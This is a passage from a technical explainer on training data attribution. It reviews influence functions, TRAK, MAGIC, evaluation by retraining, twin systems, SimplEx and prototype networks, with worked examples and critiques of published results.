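3. Score each training example with φ′ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where φ′ is the shortened gradient for the new input, Φ contains those for all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability of example i's correct label.
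4. Repeat this for several networks trained on random subsets of the data, and average the results.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the scores smaller than that amount to zero.

In the third step, ΦᵀΦ, which is only k × k, replaces the Hessian. Park and colleagues note that the influence function gives the same score with a Gauss-Newton Hessian. The factor 1 − pᵢ is again the prediction error, so poorly fitted examples count for more. Averaging over networks reduces differences due to random starting parameters. The random subsets help with duplicates, because some networks train on only one of two copies. The last step is based on earlier evidence that each output depends on relatively few training examples.

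Park and colleagues justify the projection with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that dot products change little. Hu, Hu and colleagues show that this guarantee is not enough in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026), because the score also involves the inverse of a matrix that the projection has changed. Without damping, the projection preserves all influence scores between training gradients only if k is at least the rank of the original matrix. In a network with more parameters than training examples, that rank is typically about the number of examples, which would be over a million for ImageNet.

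With damping, the required k depends instead on the effective dimension, the sum of λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ) over the curvatures λⱼ in the matrix's main directions. Suppose three directions have curvatures of 100, 10 and 1, and another 1,000 have a curvature of 0.001. The matrix's rank is 1,003, but with a λ of 0.1 the effective dimension is only about 13. The projection can be smaller because damping greatly reduces the contribution of the 1,000 flat directions. In an undamped influence function, a single example can have its greatest effect in those directions.

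In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analysed the errors from each step of TRAK. They found that the linear approximation and the projection can both cause large errors, and that TRAK's ranking can differ substantially from the true one. But examples with much more influence than others still got much higher scores. TRAK can therefore produce a useful shortlist of influential examples, though the order within it is unreliable. They proved their main results for models with fewer parameters than training examples, a condition that many large networks do not meet.

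## Testing whether the retrieved training examples explain the prediction

Latent similarity, gradient similarity and influence functions often return different training examples for the same prediction. One test is whether the examples look right for the prediction, which is mostly what Hanawa and colleagues checked. Another is to remove the examples from the training set, retrain the network and see whether the prediction changes.

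### Three tests for 14 measures

Hanawa and colleagues tested 14 measures. Nine compare vectors by Euclidean distance, cosine or dot product. Each vector contains the raw input, the activations in the last hidden layer, or the activations in all hidden layers. The other five compare gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters. They are the gradient dot product, the gradient cosine, the influence function, relative influence, and the Fisher kernel, which replaces the Hessian in the influence function with a related matrix.

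The first test adapts the parameter randomisation test for heatmaps. It ranks all training examples by their relevance to a test input, once using the trained network and once using a network with random parameters. If the relevance measure depends on what the network has learned, the correlation between the two rankings should be close to zero.

The identical-class test checks whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class that the network predicted. Hanawa and colleagues argue that people will start to ignore a model if the explanation for the answer "cat" is a picture of a dog. For the identical-subclass test, they randomly merged the classes of each dataset into two groups and trained networks to predict only the group. If cats and frogs are in the same group, the top-ranked example for a picture of a cat should still be a cat.

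The tests were run on both logistic regression models and neural networks, using two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets. The table gives the average share of test inputs that passed.

| Measure | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
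| Euclidean distance, all layers | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine, inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, inputs | Failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Dot product, last layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product, all layers | Failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
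| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, which passed the first test and had the highest average on the other two.

### What the three tests measure

Whether a measure passes the randomisation test depends on a lenient threshold. Hanawa and colleagues failed a measure if its correlation exceeded 0.7 on any dataset. Cosine similarity over all layers failed because it reached 0.78 on handwritten digits, although it reached only 0.09 and 0.02 for the two neural networks trained on CIFAR-10. Last-layer cosine passed with a correlation of 0.60 on one of the tabular datasets, although unrelated rankings would usually stay within 0.088 of zero. A layer of random weights acts much like a random projection,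 so inputs that start close together tend to stay close, and even a measure that uses what the network learned should show some correlation. A measure that ranked the training examples at random would also pass, because its rankings would be unrelated.

The gradient cosine has an advantage on the identical-class test because the gradient of the loss depends on the label. With two classes and ReLU activations, for example, the last-layer gradient factorises so that every training example from the predicted class scores zero or more, and every other example scores zero or less. The measure would therefore favour the predicted class even in a network with random weights.

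Hanawa and colleagues used gradients from the whole network and often more than two classes, but found that the labels had a similar effect. On CIFAR-10, their logistic regression model classified only 35% of the test images correctly, yet the gradient cosine passed the identical-class test for essentially all of them. A last-layer search could do as well if it considered only training examples from the predicted class.

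The label alone does not help with the identical-subclass test, where comparing only the prediction errors did about as well as chance. The gradient cosine has a small lead on this test because its average of 0.753 includes six logistic regression models, which have no hidden layers and so are left out of the latent similarity averages. On the seven neural networks alone, the gradient cosine averages about 0.72, slightly below the 0.74 for cosine over all layers. When Hanawa and colleagues required the top ten matches to share the subclass, the gradient cosine's success rate for a small CIFAR-10 network fell from 43% to 1%.

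Both class tests assess plausibility, as Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge, and a method can retrieve a plausible example without using the network. For a news headline about John Kerry's lead in a California poll, the gradient cosine retrieved a headline about a poll of Bush and Kerry. So did cosine similarity between the raw inputs, which ignores the network. The influence function retrieved a sports story about the death of a Greek judoka.

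A retrieved training example may look like a mistake if it doesn't resemble the input or share its class, but the test cannot show that it is one, because such an example can still influence the prediction. A picture of a dog might help a network recognise cats by showing it where the boundary between the two classes lies. The influence function's low scores are still a warning, because it kept selecting the same few examples with very large gradients. Finding out whether those examples affected the prediction requires removing them and retraining the network.

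### Retraining without examples

Leave-one-out retraining tests an attribution method by removing one training example at a time, retraining the model, and correlating the changes in loss with the method's scores. These changes are small, so differences between training runs can easily hide them.

The linear datamodeling score removes many examples at once. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe the procedure:

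1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its loss on the new input.
3. Predict each of these losses with the attribution method, usually by adding up the scores of the removed examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

For example, four training examples might have estimated influences of 0.4, 0.1, 0 and −0.2. The predicted change in loss is then +0.5 for removing the first two, −0.1 for removing the second and fourth, and −0.2 for removing the last two. If the actual changes are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the predictions rank the three removals correctly and the score is a perfect 1, even though the second prediction has the wrong sign.

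Each retrained network can be reused for any number of test inputs, so the score uses computation more efficiently than leave-one-out retraining. But removing random subsets seldom eliminates a whole group of similar examples. Removing a random 1% of the training set would take out only about three of the 300 watermarked cat photographs, so a high score would not show that the method could predict the effect of removing all 300.

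### Influence functions in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence functions with leave-one-out retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). Their first network, which classified irises from flower measurements, was small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

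For larger networks, they chose the test image with the highest loss and another with the median loss. For each test image, they removed the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
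| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates generally got worse in deeper networks, but the individual numbers are uncertain. Each comes from 40 training images and one test image, and a correlation of 0.36 from 40 pairs is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.6. Correlations also varied widely between test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 in the small convolutional network. Weight decay did not always help. For the CIFAR-10 test image with the highest loss, ResNet18 had a correlation of 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

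For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. Instead of retraining from scratch, Basu and colleagues started from the trained parameters and continued for two more passes through the data without the chosen image. When they ran two extra passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one of 1.2 million images would probably change the loss much less than that, so the low correlations are little evidence about whether the influence function was right.

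### The quantity that influence functions estimate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement between influence functions and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because influence functions describe changes near the trained parameters, while retraining starts from the initial ones.
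- The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the parameters close to their trained values.
- The non-convergence gap arises when training stops early, because further training changes the network even if nobody removes an example.
- Linearisation error comes from treating the response to a change in an example's weight as a straight line.
- Solver error comes from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

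The first three were the largest in every network they tested, and they consider these differences between questions rather than errors. Influence functions, they argue, approximate the proximal Bregman response function. For a trained network with parameters θ̂, this function gives the new parameters θ that minimise:

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ̂, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output for training input xᵢ, and D measures how far the new output is from the old one. The first term therefore keeps outputs on the training set close to what they were. The second pushes up the loss on the removed example z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Grosse and colleagues use this local response to interpret damped influence scores.

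Bae and colleagues trained several networks on handwritten digits and removed 20 random images from the training data, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations between the influence function's estimates and three measures of the actual change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
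| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

This is good evidence that the influence function approximates the new quantity, but some agreement was inevitable because Bae and colleagues built the first three gaps into its definition. Whether the quantity explains a prediction depends on what one wants to know. They argue that it suits common uses such as finding mislabelled examples, which do not need exact leave-one-out results.

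Retraining from the finished model is less suitable for finding out where a network learned something. Suppose a model has two parameters that both start at 0. Training example A moves the first parameter to 1, and example B moves the second to 1. Retraining without B leaves the second parameter at 0 if it starts from scratch, but at 1 if it starts from the finished model, because training on A doesn't change that parameter. The finished model fits B perfectly, so the gradient of the loss on B is zero. Both the influence function and the proximal Bregman response therefore give B no influence, even though the second parameter is 1 only because of B.

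### Randomness between training runs

Even retraining from scratch may give different answers from run to run. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small image classifiers ten times with each training image and ten times without it. They tested whether the effect of removing each image could be distinguished from the variation between runs. If removal had no effect, the p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5.

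When the random starting parameters varied, the average p-value for the effect of removing a training image was 0.331 for a set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 for 500 images from CIFAR-10. When only the order of the training images varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487. The typical removal therefore had no detectable effect on CIFAR-10. Some pairs of training and test images did show a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for those pairs.

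The gradient cosine had much lower average p-values, 0.003 and 0.356 with different starting parameters, so its scores were more consistent than the effects of removal. Consistency is useful in a measure of similarity, but it can make a training example look reliably important when its effect on the loss is unreliable.

The order of the training examples can also affect the scores. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when the training data were shuffled. In one comparison, the first example of a class received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

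A common solution is to average over runs, but an average can hide the effect of removing a training example. Suppose every run with the example gives a test image a 0.7 probability of being a cat. Without the example, half the runs give 0.4 and half give 1.0. The average is still 0.7, even though removing the example has made the prediction vary between runs.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* therefore compares the whole distribution of outputs across runs with and without an example. One of its measures is the Wasserstein distance. When each output is a single number, this is how far the values must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the cat example, it is 0.3. In a small regression experiment, removing one training point shifted the average output most, but removing a different point changed the distribution most. Removing that second point shifted the average only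 modestly but made the outputs vary much more.

The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions that don't require the loss to have a single minimum, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run. This may explain why influence functions sometimes work in deep networks that violate the assumptions of the original derivation.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

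Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the randomness by asking about one particular model. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the training examples' weights can change the result. For a prediction f̂ of the loss f after retraining, the expected squared error is normally:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

No attribution method can reduce the second term, which comes from differences between runs. With everything except the data fixed, it is zero.

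The MAGIC method computes the exact gradient of the final loss on a test input with respect to the weight of every training example. It works from the last training step back to the first. At each step, it calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the final loss through that step, then carries the gradient back to the previous step. It then sums each example's contributions into a single score.

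When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, while the best existing methods reached about 0.25. MAGIC also scored 0.97 on a 2-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The scores fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the effect of removal becomes less linear.

These results show that the effect of removing training data can be highly predictable in deep networks. They are only a partial measure of how poor the older methods are, because TRAK is designed to predict the average over many training runs and cannot predict effects specific to one run's starting point and data order.

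MAGIC also remains a local estimate. In the example with A and B, suppose each training step moves the second parameter a tenth of the way to 1. After ten steps it is at 0.65, and MAGIC's gradient predicts that removing B would lower it by 0.39. After 100 steps it is almost exactly 1, and the predicted drop is only 0.0003, although removing B would still bring it down to 0. Giving B slightly less weight only slows learning, which makes almost no difference after a long run. The high scores on real networks suggest that this problem is minor when a random 1% of the data is missing, but it could matter for a rare fact the network learned from one example.

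MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each test input, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 image, TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. For 10,000 images, MAGIC would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC would take hardly more than they do for one image. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the gradients for many test inputs together.

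MAGIC also requires that small changes in the examples' weights change the trained network smoothly, and many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point often meets it. The scores then leave out whatever the network learned in those steps.

### Errors that build up during training

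In May 2026, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined cheaper methods that also follow the path of training. They used a narrower form of leave-one-out retraining, which omits an example from one training step and replays the rest exactly. For an example z omitted at step t of a run with T steps, a method called SGD-influence estimates the change in the loss on a new input z′ as:

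η ∇L(z′, θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t)

The gradient on the right gives the direction of the change at step t. TracIn leaves out the factors in brackets, each of which uses the Hessian of the loss at a later step to describe how that step alters the change.

The formula assumes stochastic gradient descent, but most modern networks are trained with AdamW. AdamW sets each parameter's step using running averages of its gradients and squared gradients, so omitting one example also changes these averages. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula, AdamW-influence, that accounts for this. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and actual effects of omitting an example from a step.

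| Network | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻⁴ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
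| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case but took about three times the memory and computation. The relative gains can mislead, because the largest, 500%, raised a correlation from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still too low to be useful. The attribution library presented in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) already includes AdamW-influence.

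Most of the remaining error came from linearisation. This error grew with the learning rate, because larger steps move the parameters further, and with the number of training steps after the omitted example, because the errors add up. Estimates were almost perfect at every learning rate for examples near the end of training, but much worse for early examples.

The best results on digits may come from networks that had learned very little. Those networks trained for only about 78 steps, and AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, no parameter could have moved by much more than 0.001. At 10⁻³, where parameters could move a hundred times as far, the correlations were 0.205 and 0.090.

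Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each training example without retraining. The estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89 in four tests on digits. The estimate could show which scores to distrust, but they have not yet tested it on a language model.

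## Showing which parts of a training example matter

Several methods combine heatmaps with a search for similar training examples. They aim to show what those examples share with the input, which the search alone leaves out. They also aim to trace the network's use of a region back to the training examples it learned from, since a heatmap only covers the input.

### Twin systems

A twin system pairs a neural network with a nearest-neighbour search over the same training data. The network makes the predictions, and the search finds training examples to explain them. The search weights each feature by its importance to the network, which a plain search by latent similarity does not do. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, surveyed the literature and found 21 such systems. In the earliest, from 1999, a South Korean group set one input feature at a time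 to zero and measured the average change in the network's predictions. These averages gave a single set of weights for all inputs.

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, instead compare how much each feature contributed to each prediction. In a layer that feeds directly into the class scores, a unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. If more layers follow, they estimate contributions with Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation or DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference activation back through the network. They then retrieve the training examples whose contributions are closest to those of the new input. NObSP compares contributions in a similar way.

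For images, Kenny and Keane also draw a feature activation map, which shows the regions that fed into the unit that contributed most. For a handwritten 4, the maps for the image and its neighbours marked the gap at the top, which would be closed in a 9.

One test of the weights measured how often a vote among the neighbours agreed with the network. On seven tabular datasets, the average agreement was 0.990 with DeepLIFT contributions and 0.911 with unweighted features. For convolutional networks, it was 0.996 with contributions and 0.849 with plain activations. These figures exclude training examples that the network misclassified. Including them lowered the agreement but did not noticeably change the ranking of the methods.

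The method itself produces some of the high agreement, because the contributions depend on which class the network predicted. For example, suppose a layer has two units, with weights of 2 and 0 for "cat" and 0 and 2 for "dog". Activations of (1.1, 1) give the prediction "cat", and activations of (1, 1.1) give "dog". The activation vectors are 0.14 apart, but the contribution vectors, (2.2, 0) and (0, 2.2), are 3.1 apart. The search is therefore more likely to return neighbours with the same predicted class, whether or not they share anything more specific with the input. This may be why agreement with DeepLIFT was perfect on the three tabular datasets with more than two classes, but between 0.967 and 0.991 on the four with two classes, where all the contributions refer to the same output.

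In another example, a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the image's nearest neighbours in the training data were zeros that looked like sixes. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) attributes the mistake to training on such zeros. Testing this would require retraining the network without them.

*Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) also uses the last layer's weights to choose training images, but does so to explain why a network treats two classes as similar. From each class, it selects the image whose features best match the other class's weights and the image whose features match them least. It shows whole images, so the viewer still has to work out which features they share.

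### Heatmaps of the similarity between two images

Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, mark the regions that make two images similar. Their method needs only the two images and a network that pools its last feature maps, for example by averaging each one. Let α(p) be the vector of activations at position p in the first image, with one entry per feature map. Let β and β′ be the vectors of averages for the two images. With P positions, the cosine similarity of β and β′ is:

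s = Σₚ α(p) · β′ / (P ‖β‖ ‖β′‖)

Each term in the sum is one position's contribution to the similarity. These contributions form a heatmap over the first image, and swapping the images gives a heatmap over the second.

In a small example, a network has two 2 × 2 feature maps, one that responds to watermarks and one to fur. Averaging each map gives (4, 3) for a new photograph and (3, 4) for a training photograph. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96.

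| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photograph, watermark map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| New photograph, fur map | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| New photograph, share of similarity | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Training photograph, watermark map | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training photograph, fur map | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Training photograph, share of similarity | 0.48 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

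For instance, the share for the bottom right of the new photograph is 16 × 3 / (4 × 5 × 5) = 0.48. The watermark and the fur each account for half the similarity, although the watermarks are in opposite corners. One can also divide the similarity among pairs of positions, as Kauffmann and colleagues did, to show which regions match each other, which the two heatmaps do not show. Here, the pair of watermark positions would get 0.48, and a watermark paired with fur would get zero.

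The heatmaps explain the similarity but not the prediction. If the weights for "cat" are 2 for the watermark map and 0.1 for the fur map, the watermark adds 8 to the new photograph's cat score and the fur adds 0.3, yet the fur gets half of the heatmap. Comparing contributions, as a twin system does, would attribute 99.8% of the similarity to the watermark.

Some networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each feature map instead of the average. For these networks, Stylianou and colleagues assign the map's whole share to the position with that activation. They tried the method on landmarks, faces and hotel rooms. For two rooms in different hotels, the heatmaps marked similar lamps on the headboards. In one comparison of faces, a network with average pooling relied more on glasses, while one with max pooling relied more on eyebrow shape.

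They also found that the ten strongest features explained less than 30% of the similarity between pictures of the same person, so showing only a few features would leave out most of it. The rest of their evidence is mainly examples. The similarity is divided exactly among positions, but they did not test whether altering the marked pixels would make the images less similar.

### Matching a region to a region in the training set

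Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, try to show both which part of an image affected the prediction and where the network learned to use it. Their method for convolutional networks has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for the predicted class, preferably with CAM, and choose the cell with the highest value.
2. Find the 50 training images closest to the input in latent space.
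3. Make a heatmap for each of these images, and keep only the cells with more than a fifth of its maximum value.
4. Among those cells, find the one whose activations are closest to those of the chosen cell.

The method draws a box on the input and a box on a training image. In one case, a network classified a pie decorated with lemons as "lemon", and the boxes marked a lemon on the pie and the pulp of a lemon in a training image. A second version uses superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels) and also works with other kinds of network, such as vision transformers.

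Kenny and colleagues first tested the heatmaps by hiding either the marked region or everything else and measuring the class score. CAM did best overall, ahead of the feature activation maps from the earlier twin system. Hiding superpixels in ImageNet photographs lowered the score less than hiding random regions did. They suggest that the holes preserved the object's outline, so the smaller drop may reflect the shape of the holes more than the importance of what was in them.

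They then hid the marked regions in the training images, trained the network for another 2,500 steps and measured its accuracy on test images. With superpixels, accuracy on bird photographs was 45.9% when they hid the marked regions and 61.6% when they hid random ones. On ImageNet, it was 65.7% and 68.4%, respectively.

These results suggest that the marked regions were more useful for classification than random ones. But they come from hiding every superpixel that supported the class, which made up about two thirds of the average ImageNet image. They do not show that the network learned a feature from the one boxed region, since many other training images may contain the same feature.

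### Rebuilding an input from reference examples

SimplEx, which Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, explains an input as a mixture of reference examples. The user chooses the set of reference examples, called the corpus. If h is the input's latent vector and h_c the latent vector of reference example c, SimplEx finds the weights w_c that minimise:

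‖h − Σ_c w_c h_c‖

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The residual is the distance that remains, and a large residual means the corpus cannot explain the input well. SimplEx requires the class scores to be a linear function of the latent vector, so applying the same weights to the reference examples' scores approximates the input's scores.

To show which features of the reference examples matter, SimplEx uses an integrated Jacobian. Let g be the function that turns an input into its latent vector, x⁰ a baseline input with latent vector h⁰, and x_c a reference example. For feature i, the integrated Jacobian is:

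j_ci = (x_ci − x⁰_i) ∫₀¹ ∂g(x⁰ + t(x_c − x⁰))/∂x_i dt

This extends Integrated Gradients from a class score to a latent vector. The result is the shift in latent space that the feature produces between the baseline and the reference example. SimplEx then measures how far this shift points from h⁰ towards h:

p_ci = (h − h⁰) · j_ci / ‖h − h⁰‖²

If the mixture is exact, the products w_c p_ci add up to 1 over all features and reference examples. A positive product means the feature helps the mixture match the input. However, Kenny and colleagues point out that SimplEx marks features only in the reference examples, not in the input.

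Crabbé and colleagues tested the mixtures on a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer and one that classifies handwritten digits. Mixtures of about five examples reproduced the latent vectors and the outputs almost perfectly, and did better than averages of the nearest neighbours. To test the integrated Jacobian, they blackened the highest-scoring pixels in 500 reference digits and measured how much the residual grew. The residual grew more than it did with pixels chosen by ordinary Integrated Gradients when they blackened only a few pixels, and about equally when they blackened many.

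More than one mixture can fit an input well. If four reference examples have latent vectors (0, 0), (2, 2), (0, 2) and (2, 0), an input at (1, 1) is halfway between the first two and also halfway between the last two. SimplEx could therefore explain a patient's prediction equally well with two completely different pairs of patients, none of whom is especially close to the patient.

The choice of corpus can also change the conclusion. Crabbé and colleagues trained the cancer model on American patients and applied it to British ones. For one British patient the model misclassified, the mixture of American patients looked reassuring because they resembled the patient and the model had classified them all correctly. In the mixture of British patients, the model had misclassified the one with the largest weight. The British mixture was more useful as a warning, although the model had not trained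 on any of those patients. SimplEx therefore attributes predictions to training examples only if the user takes the corpus from the training set, and even then its weights measure similarity, not influence.

### Words inside influential training texts

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) look for words that make a training text influential. Their method, training-feature attribution, is meant to find artifacts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in the real task.

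The method takes a text classifier, its training set and test texts on which an artifact may mislead the classifier. For each test text, it scores the training texts by Euclidean similarity or by relative influence, which corrects for large gradients. It then scores the words in the highest-scoring training texts, for example with the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training text. This gradient shows which small changes to the text would most change its estimated influence on the prediction.

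The user can view the results as heatmaps, or count which words most often rank highest in the training texts with the highest and lowest scores. They can also train a simple word-based classifier to tell the most influential texts from the least influential, and list the words with the largest weights. Finally, the user changes the suspected artifact in some test texts and checks whether the predictions change.

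Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the method on two known artifacts. The first was numerical ratings in film reviews, such as "8/10". Replacing each rating r with 10 − r flipped the prediction for 34 of 100 test reviews, so the classifier used the ratings. To test the method, they checked whether a number from 1 to 10 appeared among its top five words.

The second was word overlap in a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier often wrongly answered yes when the second sentence reused words from the first, as with "The banker is in a tall building" and "The banker is tall". This problem does not show in a heatmap of such a test pair, because every word of the second sentence is also in the first. Training pairs contain words that do not overlap, so the researchers could check whether the top word in a training pair appeared in both sentences.

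| Method | Found a rating | Marked an overlapping word |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient, test text only | 64% | – |
| Integrated Gradients, test text only | 78% | – |
| Similarity and gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Similarity and Integrated Gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Similarity and word classifier | 99% | – |
| Relative influence and gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| Relative influence and Integrated Gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
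| Relative influence and word classifier | 48% | – |

For overlap, the combined methods found something that a heatmap of the test text could not. Their advantage is less clear for ratings, where only three of the six combinations beat Integrated Gradients applied to the test review. The best combination for ratings also differs from the best one for overlap, so someone looking for an unknown artifact would not know which to choose.

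The researchers also found new artifacts. In a classifier for toxic tweets, the words and symbols that stood out in the training texts included "@", "!", "you" and "white". Masking "white" flipped 33.3% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, and masking "!" flipped 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. The researchers had noticed nothing obvious when they read the influential tweets with no words or symbols marked.

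For a classifier that answers yes-or-no questions, the influential training texts often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Changing the question to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but it reversed only 23% of them. This suggests that the classifier does not properly use the meaning of the question.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the need for suitable test texts the biggest limitation. If the artifact predicts the correct label in every test text, the model may make no mistakes to investigate.

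### Errors that carry over

Combining two methods does not correct the errors of either. The heatmaps over two similar images and the boxes on matching regions can both mislead, because a cell can depend on more of the image than it covers. Two cells may therefore match because of something outside the marked regions. Twin systems and SimplEx can inherit the baseline problem of Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, for example, SimplEx gives every black pixel in a reference image a score of zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

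Training-feature attribution relies on estimates of how much each training example influenced a prediction, and these are often inaccurate in deep networks. If an estimate is wrong, the marked words may correctly explain a training text's score even though the text had little effect on the prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the known problems of the methods it combines. Their final step, changing the test text, can confirm that the classifier uses a word, but not that it learned to do so from the retrieved texts.

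Errors can also accumulate. If a heatmap marked the right region 80% of the time, a search found a relevant training example 70% of the time, and their errors were independent, both would be right only 56% of the time. The combined explanation may still look more convincing because it shows two regions that resemble each other.

### Networks that compare patches with prototypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, avoid explaining a finished network by building the comparison into a new one. Their network, ProtoPNet, learns ten prototypes for each class. A prototype is a vector with as many entries as the network has feature maps, so it can be compared with the activations in any cell. If d is the distance between a prototype and a cell, their similarity is:

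log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant. The similarity is large when d is close to zero and falls towards zero as d grows. ProtoPNet takes each prototype's highest similarity to any cell in the image, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these values, using learned weights.

Training ProtoPNet takes three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes so that each image has a cell close to a prototype of its own class and no cell close to a prototype of another class. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same class, so that it can be shown as a patch of that image. The third adjusts the last layer's weights to reduce reliance on prototypes from other classes. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet computed a similarity of 6.499 between the bird's head and a training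 bird's head, and 4.392 between their wings.

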